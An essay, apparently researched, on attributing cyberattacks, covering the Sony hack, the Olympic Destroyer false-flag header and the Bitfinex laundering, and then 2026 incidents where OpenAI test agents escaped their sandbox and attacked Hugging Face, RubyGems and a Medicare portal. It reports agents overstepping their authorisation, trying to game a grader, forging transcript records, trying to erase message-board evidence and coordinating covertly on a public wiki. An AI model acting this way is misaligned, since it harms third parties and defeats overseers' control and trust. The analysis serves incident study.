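"Kim Hyon Woo" was probably an alias, but Park had used his own name for work. Chosun Expo, a front company for the North Korean government, sent programmers to Dalian, China, to earn foreign currency. They did ordinary jobs for clients, some of whom knew they were hiring North Koreans. In January 2011 a manager emailed one client to introduce a new developer, "Pak Jin Hek", another spelling of Park's name. The manager attached a résumé with Park's date of birth, his university in Pyongyang, his programming languages and a photograph.

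In other messages, Park told a correspondent that he was engaged and would go home in September 2011 to get married. The user of an account in his name emailed himself a map link titled "My Current Location", which pointed to Dalian. In September 2013 another North Korean programmer emailed the client that Park was among the "dismissed personnel", and attached a letter that gave his passport number. Shields thinks Park had returned to North Korea before the attack on Sony.

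The group had tried to keep its hacking accounts separate from accounts like these, and Shields argues that this makes the lapses more significant. One lapse was the shared archive, and another involved a service that tells the sender when somebody opens an email. The user of ttykim1018 had set up the service for only two of the account's 41 contacts, tty198410 and an account registered to Jin Hyok Park. In September 2012, somebody also sent an email from Park's account through one of the proxy services that the group used for hacking.

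The case is weakest at this last step, because several people shared the accounts. A man other than Park, who presented himself as a North Korean official, used one of the busiest attack accounts to discuss shipments of goods. Shields claims only that Park was at least one of the people with access and that he belonged to the conspiracy. The archive is much more probable if the hackers worked with Chosun Expo than if they had no connection to it, so its likelihood ratio for the company is high. But the archive would also be there if one of Park's colleagues had done the hacking. The ratio between the two men is therefore close to 1, and the archive does little to answer Lin's question of who in the office was at the keyboard.

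Officials believed that Park was in North Korea when they announced the charges, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018). The US Treasury imposed sanctions on him and Chosun Expo. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Charges North Korean Hacker for WannaCry and Sony Cyber Attacks* (2018) describes the charges as part of an American strategy to deter attacks by "naming and shaming" the people responsible. Prosecutors charged two more North Koreans alongside him in 2021, again with no one to put on trial. Investigators had taken three and a half years to name Park, and Shields wrote that the group was still attacking new victims.

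### Olympic Destroyer's false flag

A false flag is evidence that an offender plants so that investigators will blame someone else. The Olympic Destroyer malware contained one of the most elaborate false flags yet found. It struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on the day of the opening ceremony in February 2018, disrupting the Games' website and wireless network. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* lists other victims, including two ski resort hotels and the French technology company Atos.

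Part of the malware was a wiper, a program that destroys files, and its method looked like the work of the Lazarus group, security companies' name for the hackers behind the Sony attack. The resemblance meant little by itself. Analysts at Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research arm, point out that two groups may take code from the same source, and one may copy another on purpose. Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about hackers, makes a similar point. Software can measure exactly how many bytes two programs share, but an expert still has to work out why they share them.

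Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had access to a server at one of the hotels, and its analysts found what looked like much better evidence, which they describe on the company's research site, Securelist. Microsoft's standard tools for building Windows programs add a short block of data near the start of the file, known as the Rich header. It lists which versions of the tools were used and how many components each one produced, and few people ever look at it. The wiper's Rich header was identical to one in malware by Bluenoroff, the part of Lazarus that robs banks. If the header was genuine, somebody had built both programs in the same way with the same tools.

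The analysts then checked whether the header fitted the program it was in. It listed Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from 1998. This was consistent with Lazarus, since most North Korean malware of this type came from the same compiler, according to Shields. But the wiper referred to a Windows component newer than Visual Studio 6, and it began with the kind of instructions that only the 2010 version of Visual Studio produces. When the analysts built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, its header was completely different. For example, it listed 99 functions borrowed from Windows, while the wiper's header listed 77.

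They concluded that somebody had copied the header from a Bluenoroff program into the wiper. A second copy of the malware, uploaded from France to a public scanning service on the day of the attack, supported this because its header appeared to be genuine. According to its time stamp, the attackers had built this copy less than two hours after they hit the hotels. They had also removed a one-hour delay before the computers shut down, so they were probably in a hurry and forgot to add the false header. This time stamp could also be forged, but the mismatch in the first copy does not depend on it.

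Proving the forgery didn't show who was behind it. Vitaly Kamluk, a Kaspersky researcher, was certain that the attackers had planted the header but told reporters he did not know who they were, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* noted that the attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had used before. This was weak evidence, since both companies had plenty of other customers and analysts who had found one false trace had more reason to doubt the others.

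Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security firm FireEye, got further by concentrating on how the attackers had broken in, as Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2019. Matonis started with an infected Word document from the Olympic attack and found similar documents aimed at people in Ukraine. He traced the servers behind them to a web address that the FBI had already listed in a warning about attacks on American state election offices in 2016. The attackers had disguised the wiper carefully, but their servers still linked them to their earlier work.

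In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) lists the Winter Olympics among their alleged targets. *Summary* (Fry and Rebo, 2020), published on the legal site Lawfare, explains that the indictment covers attacks from November 2015 to October 2019, some of which caused blackouts. Prosecutors alleged that two of the officers had written parts of Olympic Destroyer and that the conspirators had deliberately imitated Lazarus. Sofacy is usually identified with a different GRU unit, so Kaspersky's clue pointed to the agency that prosecutors later accused, but not to the unit. No court has tried the six officers, and prosecutors have not fully explained in public how they traced the servers to them.

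### Planting a fingerprint and planting a header

The forger of the Rich header needed only a file editor and a copy of some Lazarus malware, which security researchers share. The forger could work from a desk and paste the same bytes into any number of files. An AI agent could imitate a known group's methods in a similar way.

To plant a fingerprint, an offender has to get another person's print, transfer it convincingly to an object and take the object to the scene, where he may be seen or leave traces of his own. The best-known culprits have been police officers, who have access to both the prints and the evidence. In the early 1990s, investigators discovered that New York state troopers had been taking suspects' prints from police records and claiming to have found them at crime scenes.

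DNA is easier to plant, because a burglar can pick up a stranger's cigarette end in the street and drop it in the house he is robbing. A well-equipped forger could also fabricate DNA evidence. In *Authentication of forensic DNA samples* (2010), Dan Frumkin and colleagues removed the white cells, which carry the DNA, from a woman's blood and added DNA copied from a man's hair. The blood then matched the man in an ordinary forensic test. DNA can also reach a crime scene by accident. In 2012 police in California charged Lukis Anderson with murder because his DNA was on the victim's fingernails, although he had been in hospital that night. The same paramedics had treated both men and had apparently carried Anderson's DNA to the victim.

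Bodily traces can be forged, but the forger or an accomplice has to go to each scene to plant them. A remote intruder can plant digital traces in many places without travelling, which gives him a large advantage, though he still has to make the false traces agree with everything else he leaves. The Olympic forger failed because the false header contradicted the program, which he had written himself.

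Records kept by somebody else are harder to forge. Anyone framing Park would have needed Google's logs to show years of connections between Park's work accounts and the hackers' accounts. They would have had to control the accounts for years or break into Google, and both are much harder than pasting a header into malware. Investigators therefore have good reason to give more weight to a provider's records than to anything inside the malware.

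### Following the Bitfinex money

In August 2016 a hacker broke into Bitfinex, a bitcoin exchange, and took 119,754 bitcoins, worth about $71 million at the time. For more than five years, anyone with an internet connection could see where most of them were.

Bitcoin permanently records every payment in a public ledger called the blockchain. Each entry gives the amount and the addresses that sent and received it. An address is a string of letters and numbers, and whoever has the matching private key, a secret number, can spend the bitcoin it holds. The ledger contains no names. A thief can create as many new addresses as he wants and pass the money between them, but each transfer adds another public entry.

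Analysts follow stolen coins from one address to the next and try to work out which addresses belong to the same person. If a payment draws on several addresses at once, those addresses probably have one owner, because the payer normally needs the private keys to all of them. This inference can fail, because some services combine payments from unrelated people specifically to mislead analysts. Even when it is correct, investigators still don't know the owner's name. To learn it, they generally have to wait until the owner deals with a business that knows its customers. Exchanges that turn bitcoin into dollars are the obvious place to look, because many countries legally require them to check who their customers are.

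Most of the coins stolen from Bitfinex stayed in the thief's wallet, his collection of addresses and keys. About a fifth of the stolen coins began to move in January 2017, in a long series of small payments. According to the statement of facts that American prosecutors filed in February 2022, some went through AlphaBay, an illegal online market. AlphaBay pooled its users' money, so investigators could not match the coins leaving the market to those entering it from the ledger alone. Police seized AlphaBay's servers in July 2017, and its records may have helped them trace the coins after they left the market.

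From there the money passed through exchange accounts opened under false names. When one exchange asked the supposed owners to prove their identities, they abandoned the accounts with money still inside. Other funds went to accounts in the real names of Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan, a married couple in Manhattan. Some of the money paid for a $500 Walmart gift card. Somebody spent part of the card's balance through an account in Morgan's name and gave the couple's home address for delivery.

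Investigators now had two names and an address, but not the coins. They obtained a search warrant for Lichtenstein's online storage and found an encrypted file, which they decrypted on 31 January 2022. It listed about 2,000 bitcoin addresses with their private keys, which gave the government control of more than 94,000 of the stolen bitcoins, by then worth about $3.6 billion. Agents arrested the couple a week later.

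Tracing payments had connected Lichtenstein and Morgan to the stolen coins but had not shown who broke into Bitfinex, so prosecutors charged them with laundering the money. In 2023 Lichtenstein pleaded guilty and admitted that he was the hacker. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison and Morgan to 18 months. Seizing the private keys mattered as much as the arrests, because anyone else with a copy could have kept spending the coins.

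The tracing took five and a half years, but the couple could not remove the evidence. Like a stored DNA sample, a payment on the ledger is still there when police have better methods. Investigating the Sony attack was more urgent, because an email company might have deleted the relevant logs before the FBI asked for them.

Lichtenstein and Park were identifiable for similar reasons. Lichtenstein wanted to spend the money, and exchanges and shops require customers' details. Park had an employer whose clients wanted to know who was writing their software. Both men had tried to separate their hacking from the rest of their lives, but the same person or small office was doing both, and over several years connections between the two appeared. In the Olympic case, the public evidence relied on a group's working habits and led to an organisation. The evidence prosecutors then used to identify individual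 officers is largely unpublished.

### How far attribution can be trusted

Many security experts have doubted that anyone can reliably attribute a computer attack. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack in December 2014, the security writer Bruce Schneier found the public evidence unconvincing, and the company Norse argued that a former Sony employee had been involved. The sceptics pointed out that hackers borrow each other's code and send their traffic through innocent people's computers. They also objected that governments keep their best evidence secret, so outsiders have to take the conclusion on trust.

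Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan replied to this kind of scepticism in "Attributing Cyber Attacks" (*Journal of Strategic Studies*, 2015). They argue that investigators reduce their uncertainty gradually, and that it is a mistake to treat attribution as either solved or unsolvable. Investigators try to establish how the attack worked (the technical level), what the attackers were trying to do (the operational level), and who was responsible and why (the strategic level). How far they get depends on their skill, money and time, and governments commit more of these when more is at stake.

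In "'Going Dark' Versus a 'Golden Age for Surveillance'" (2011), Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad answered the FBI's complaint that encryption was leaving it unable to read suspects' messages. They accepted that police had lost access to some communications but argued that police had gained access to much more. Mobile phones record where people go, online accounts show whom they know, and companies keep databases about almost everything else they do. Swire and Ahmad were writing about criminal suspects in general, most of whom make little effort to hide their digital activity.

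The Olympic attack is the sceptics' best case, because investigators who trusted the strongest-looking trace in the malware would have blamed the wrong country. Kaspersky's analysts avoided this mistake partly because they thought the match was too good to be true, and a more careful forger might have fooled them. The attack also shows a weakness in Swire and Ahmad's argument, because the forger could copy from the mass of published material about Lazarus. Rid and Buchanan's argument fits the case better, because later work on the servers reduced uncertainty that remained after analysis of the wiper.

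The sceptics in the Sony case were right to complain in 2014 that the FBI had published very little evidence. The evidence in the 2018 affidavit is far stronger, and the theory about a former employee cannot easily explain why the same people then robbed a bank in Bangladesh. The case fits Rid and Buchanan's account well. The American government considered the attack a matter of national security, so it paid for years of work and sent about 85 requests for evidence abroad. It would not have done this for an accountancy firm with four hundred clients. Even with these resources, investigators could not use an American warrant to get records from Chosun Expo's office in Pyongyang showing what Park himself had typed.

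Bitfinex supports Swire and Ahmad most clearly. The ledger was public, the exchanges kept customer files, and a court could order a company to open the online storage account that held the private keys. Encryption did protect the keys for a while. The sceptics have little to dispute here, because the keys confirmed what the tracing had suggested and Lichtenstein then confessed.

Investigators eventually made progress on all three cases, however, so they are a poor guide to the usual result. Third Way, a Washington think tank, estimated in *To Catch a Hacker* (2018) that fewer than 1% of the computer crimes reported to American authorities each year led to an arrest, far below even the clearance rate for burglary.

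## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face and OpenAI took nine days to work out whose AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, whereas the FBI took three and a half years to name Park. The agents had no employer, résumé or home address that could identify them. Hugging Face had collected far more evidence than most hacking victims get, but it could not tell whose agents they were. The two companies could work it out because OpenAI had detailed records of what its agents had done.

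### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face stores AI models and the datasets that people use to train and test them. Anyone can upload a dataset, and the company's servers open it to show visitors a preview. On Saturday 11 July 2026 an intruder uploaded datasets that made these servers reveal credentials (passwords and digital keys) and then run the intruder's commands. By Monday the intruder had used stolen credentials to reach several internal systems and copied private data and source code.

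Hugging Face uses a language model to sort serious security alerts from routine ones, and the company discovered the intrusion from several related alerts. It cut off the intruder on Monday 13 July. The company has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach an engineer within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on Thursday 16 July. The company said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, taking many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, which are computers isolated from the rest of a network. It said that the system's control channel had moved itself around on public services, and that the agents seemed to be running on software designed for security research. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI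 agent behind internal breach* (2026) contrasts this with earlier attacks, in which hackers had used AI only for individual tasks such as writing phishing emails.

All of this was class evidence. It pointed to somebody who ran AI agents on this kind of software, which could have been a criminal gang, a government or a university laboratory. Hugging Face said it did not know which model was involved, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safety rules someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights).

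Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with some of its safeguards switched off. Neither of the possibilities Hugging Face had suggested was right, and an investigator who took them as a complete list would have looked for a dishonest customer or someone with their own hardware. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement, but the public did not learn whose agents they were until OpenAI said so five days later.

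### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

On 27 July Hugging Face published a much fuller timeline. Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day.

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
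|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking into Hugging Face's servers and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

More than a quarter of these actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the intruder had extracted anything from Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face knew about them because it had recovered some of the intruder's own logs while shutting the intrusion down. The logs were in a hacked sandbox that the intruder had used as its base, and which a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face then matched the logs to the records on its own servers. The logs showed what the intruder had done but didn't identify it.

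The sources date the start of the incident from different events. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI counts from 8 July, when its agents first reached the public internet after a rebuild of the test environment. Hugging Face's record starts with the first action in the logs it recovered. OpenAI dates the break-in at Hugging Face itself to 11–13 July, which agrees with Hugging Face's statement that it happened over a weekend.

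A smaller mismatch is that OpenAI's first record of an agent running commands on the Modal sandbox is from 08:30 on 9 July, six hours after Hugging Face's first entry. The earlier entries may be failed attempts, since the logs also include input the agents submitted to the program running on the sandbox.

Reading so many events by hand would have taken days, so Hugging Face used language models. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

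Agents running on GLM-5.2 analyzed the whole log. They built a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. They also deciphered most of the commands the intruder had encrypted. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours. Language models make mistakes at this kind of work, but engineers could check many of the results against the company's server records, such as whether someone had used a certain key at a certain time.

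### What OpenAI found on 19 and 20 July

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they got onto the internet by exploiting flaws in software that OpenAI ran inside the test environment. OpenAI did not know that any of them had attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face before either company knew that the attack had come from OpenAI. According to OpenAI, it read about the incident and got in touch on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. The technical report, which gives 17 July, is later and more detailed than the talk, so its date is probably right.

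At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity on an internal server that supplied software packages to the agents. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. They had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face, because the alert concerned a separate episode in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, nearly a week after Hugging Face had shut out the earlier ones. Without that episode, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover what the earlier agents had done.

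OpenAI also had earlier chances to notice. On 27 June its staff followed up an alert and found ExploitGym agents exchanging messages through the same internal server, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the server failed, staff found that somebody had taken control of it. They replaced it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The evidence was in OpenAI's logs throughout, but nobody was looking for an attack on another company.

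On 20 July OpenAI's investigators examined an account on an outside storage service that the technical report calls Organization 1. The agents had used the account to store stolen material, including credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face added that its investigation had also turned up the storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

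Each of these three matches had a possible innocent explanation. Some Hugging Face credentials were on the public internet, where the agents had found 14 of them in one dataset, so a second intruder could have found the same ones. The password for the storage account had also leaked. The server's name pointed to OpenAI, but OpenAI could have been another victim, like Karen in Lin's example, or somebody could have planted the name, as with the false header in Olympic Destroyer.

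Together the three matches were much stronger evidence than any one alone, because two unrelated intruders were very unlikely to have used the same storage account and the same stolen keys in the same few days. But an investigator could not simply multiply the three likelihood ratios. The account and key matches were not independent, because anyone who had got into the storage account could have found the keys there.

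OpenAI could then check the match against its transcripts, which record the task each agent received, the commands it gave and the reasoning it wrote down. The transcripts contain the attack. Hugging Face said it cut off access on 13 July, and in transcripts from that day, agents wrote that their Hugging Face keys had stopped working.

The records also showed that agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, the day after the match.

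OpenAI owned both the model and the machines the agents ran on, so it could begin to stop them without asking anyone. It had halted the test by 20 July. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of research models and locked away the weights. On 29 July, nine days after the match, they found and shut down another version from the same family that had still been running with little traffic.

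### Counting the agents

Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", but only OpenAI's records could show how many agents there had been. OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study those records: METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the investigators learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

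They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board inside OpenAI's systems and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had searched its records for every ExploitGym agent whose transcript mentioned the board. To find out how many agents this search had missed, Wijk and colleagues took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

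On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had only about 285 transcripts, which led to mistakes. For example, many messages contained the word PHASEONE, which they took to be a stage of some large project. With the fuller collection, they could trace messages to their authors and found that PHASEONE was an agent's name. Hackers' nicknames cause the same difficulty, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a name belongs to one person or several. The transcripts allowed Wijk and colleagues to confirm that each name on the board usually belonged to one agent.

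They could therefore attribute individual steps to particular instances, which is the hardest level of attribution for outsiders to reach. Agent 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and early the next morning became the first to extract data from a production server. That afternoon, agent JAN183411 became the first to run commands on a production server. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

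None of this would have helped anyone make an arrest. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. The eleven agents that seemed most important in coordinating the attack had all stopped by early that day. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents a day later, and OpenAI's alert came a week later. The weights that the agents had run on were unaffected.

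### Recorded reasoning as evidence of motive

Hugging Face inferred a motive mainly from what the intruder had taken. The only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. After OpenAI disclosed that the agents were being tested on ExploitGym, Hugging Face concluded that they had wanted to cheat by stealing the answers. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face investigator, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

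Wijk and colleagues, who could read what the agents wrote as they worked, concluded instead that the agents' main aim was to learn how to fool an automated marker that they believed would read their transcripts, and how that marker worked. ExploitGym's designers estimate that roughly 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by accident, because the weakness that an agent is supposed to exploit cannot be exploited. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the marker to reject any answer obtained in the wrong way.

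The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had got its answer. Investigators at Hugging Face could hardly have guessed that hundreds of agents had attacked the company to get around a nonexistent check.

Wijk and colleagues sampled 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment and had an AI model label the reasons in each agent's transcript. An agent could have several reasons.

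| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the marker, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

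When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the marker for about 60% and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%.

The agents' recorded reasoning is good evidence of motive because they wrote it during the attack and apparently not for investigators. Many of them wanted to falsify the record of their actions to fool the marker, but they showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning. One seemed unsure whether its reasoning was recorded at all, writing, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

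The agents' reasoning is also evidence of what they had taken into account. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's systems. Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Such passages make it difficult to argue that all the agents mistook the attack for part of the test.

However, a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affected its behaviour. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at the cases in which a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about a quarter of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Those models are older than the ones in the attack, and the tasks were much shorter, but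 the result is a reason not to treat an agent's reasoning as a full account of why it acted.

How investigators read the reasoning is another source of error. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so Wijk and colleagues had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. This took roughly $400,000 worth of computing and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers did not have time to inspect the 100 sets of labels closely. Elsewhere, the model had missed a large amount of data for one chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

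GPT-5.6 Sol was also a strange choice for analysing the attack, because some of the attacking agents had run on it. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis by the model suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

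The passages that humans read themselves are therefore better evidence than the percentages, and the split between 60% and 30% is only a rough guide. The agents' behaviour also gives some support to the broader conclusion about the marker. They could already produce the correct answers two days before the attack, so stealing more answers would have gained them little.

Knowing an agent's motive also does not settle who should answer for the attack. This is Lin's problem of the responsible party, and complete logs do not solve it. OpenAI says it did not intend any of the attack. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread much further than its author intended. A court convicted the author under the same law. Schneier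 also suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, before they reached Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents accessed a government portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

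| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI connected the access to its agents | 20 July, 9 days later | August, 44 to 74 days later |
| The victim learned whose agents they were | 20 July, 9 days after the access | 10 September, 84 days after the access |

OpenAI therefore knew about the Medicare access between 10 and 40 days before the Australian government did. In the Hugging Face case, it shared its suspicion the day it made the connection.

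The same company was responsible both times, so differences in skill or equipment are unlikely to explain the longer delay. More plausibly, the difference arose because Hugging Face noticed its intruder and published an account within a week, which gave OpenAI's staff an incident to compare with their own findings. Without a victim's report, a developer has to recognise one unauthorised visit among everything its agents have done online.

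The outside review could not have filled this gap. OpenAI set its period as 26 June to 13 July, which began eight days after the Medicare access. (Fortune (2026) gives the starting date as 7 July. Wijk and colleagues explain that 26 June was the formal limit but that nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later.)

### A cooperative company with intact logs

OpenAI's agents were running inside the company that kept the evidence, so they were in a much better position to interfere with it than the hackers who attacked Sony, who had no way to alter Google's logs.

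By 13 July some agents had administrator access to the server that held their message board, and by 19 July they controlled more of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed. They thought it unlikely that agents had changed the copy significantly, but could not rule it out.

They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. Every case they detected was a small and obvious test, but a skilful forgery would have been harder to detect. Hugging Face's records are therefore valuable as a separate check on some of the most important events.

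The investigation also depended on OpenAI's willingness to cooperate. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day OpenAI staff found the credentials, and it later gave Wijk and colleagues, who were outside investigators, more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But it decided which dates they could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They had to request data because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no payment apart from free computing, and they say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed. They also admit they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

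Hugging Face would have had some leads even if OpenAI had kept quiet. It had the name of OpenAI's server and the storage account, and its systems had rejected some of the agents' requests as automated traffic from an OpenAI server. Police could have used this evidence to seek a warrant, and they would probably have reached OpenAI eventually. To learn whether the agents belonged to a customer, a thief or OpenAI itself, they would still have needed OpenAI's internal records, which an American court could compel it to hand over.

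Some researchers have proposed a routine way to link victims' records with those of AI vendors, so that a match would not depend on a chance request to cancel some passwords. The outsiders who discovered other agent activity from May 2026 had no vendor logs and had to work from what the agents had left in public.

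## The RubyGems and German wiki cases: outsiders attribute agents from public traces

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers share packages of code for the programming language Ruby. On 11 and 12 May 2026, somebody uploaded more than 2,000 packages to it, mostly from new accounts. The RubyGems team treated this as an attack, closed registration for four days and removed more than 500 packages. Nobody publicly named the uploader until 11 September, when three researchers in the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, published *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026). They used evidence from the packages to argue that a swarm of OpenAI's agents was responsible.

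### What analysts thought in May

Anyone can download a gem and read its code, so security analysts could study the packages directly. *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government* (Edwards, 2026), a report for the security company Socket, describes a campaign that Socket named GemStuffer. The packages contained programs that fetched pages from British councils' websites, put them inside new gems and published those gems on RubyGems.

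The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026) describes an uploader who seemed to be using the registry to store council papers that anyone could already read, though The Hacker News could not tell why. People who upload malware to a registry usually hope that programmers will install it, but the article quotes Socket's view that these packages did not look "designed for mass developer compromise". Many had few downloads or none, and the code was repetitive and easy to notice.

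The registry's defenders also disagreed on what to call it. According to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*, the security specialist Maciej Mensfeld called it a major malicious attack, while Marty Haught, a board member of the non-profit that runs RubyGems, called it a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign". They could stop the flood without knowing who was behind it, by closing registration. But the uploader came back after registration reopened, with 5 packages in late May and 83 on 18 June.

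The purpose makes more sense if the uploader was a group of agents with research questions and restricted access to the web. When someone publishes a gem, a separate site, RubyDoc.info, automatically builds documentation for it. The agents got that site's servers to run their code and fetch the pages they wanted. One of them left a comment in its package describing the contents as a "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark Jan 2026 docs" (Southwark is a London borough). The agents also tried to steal users' access keys through a previously unreported flaw in RubyGems. Kitts and colleagues could not tell whether this worked, but Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio* cites the registry's operator as saying it failed.

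### Messages on a dormant German wiki

The evidence that eventually explained GemStuffer came from another website. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen started looking for other AI agents on the open web. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the four reasoned that an agent allowed only to read web pages might look for old software with quirks that let a reader leave something behind. They asked Kimi K3, an open-weight model, what kinds of software might have such quirks. Its list included early wikis, and when they asked for examples it suggested UseModWiki, which is more than 20 years old.

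In late August they found what they were looking for on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that hardly anyone still used. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the agents made about 18,000 posts. They signed them with 3,700 different names over six weeks, according to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

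The number of agents is uncertain because the researchers had no transcripts like those Wijk and colleagues used to match names to agents in the Hugging Face case.

The agents were mostly exchanging answers to timed research questions. They began posting links on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned up on 2 June. The busiest week began on 16 June, when the agents made about 13,000 edits. On 19 June they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July. Willison presumes OpenAI had shut the agents down.

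The researchers concluded that the authors were AI agents because they worked at superhuman speed and concentrated on the kind of technical question that AI companies use in tests. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report, describe the evidence that these were OpenAI's agents in particular:

- About half of the agents had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26".
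- Public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses.
- OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly after the agents had left.

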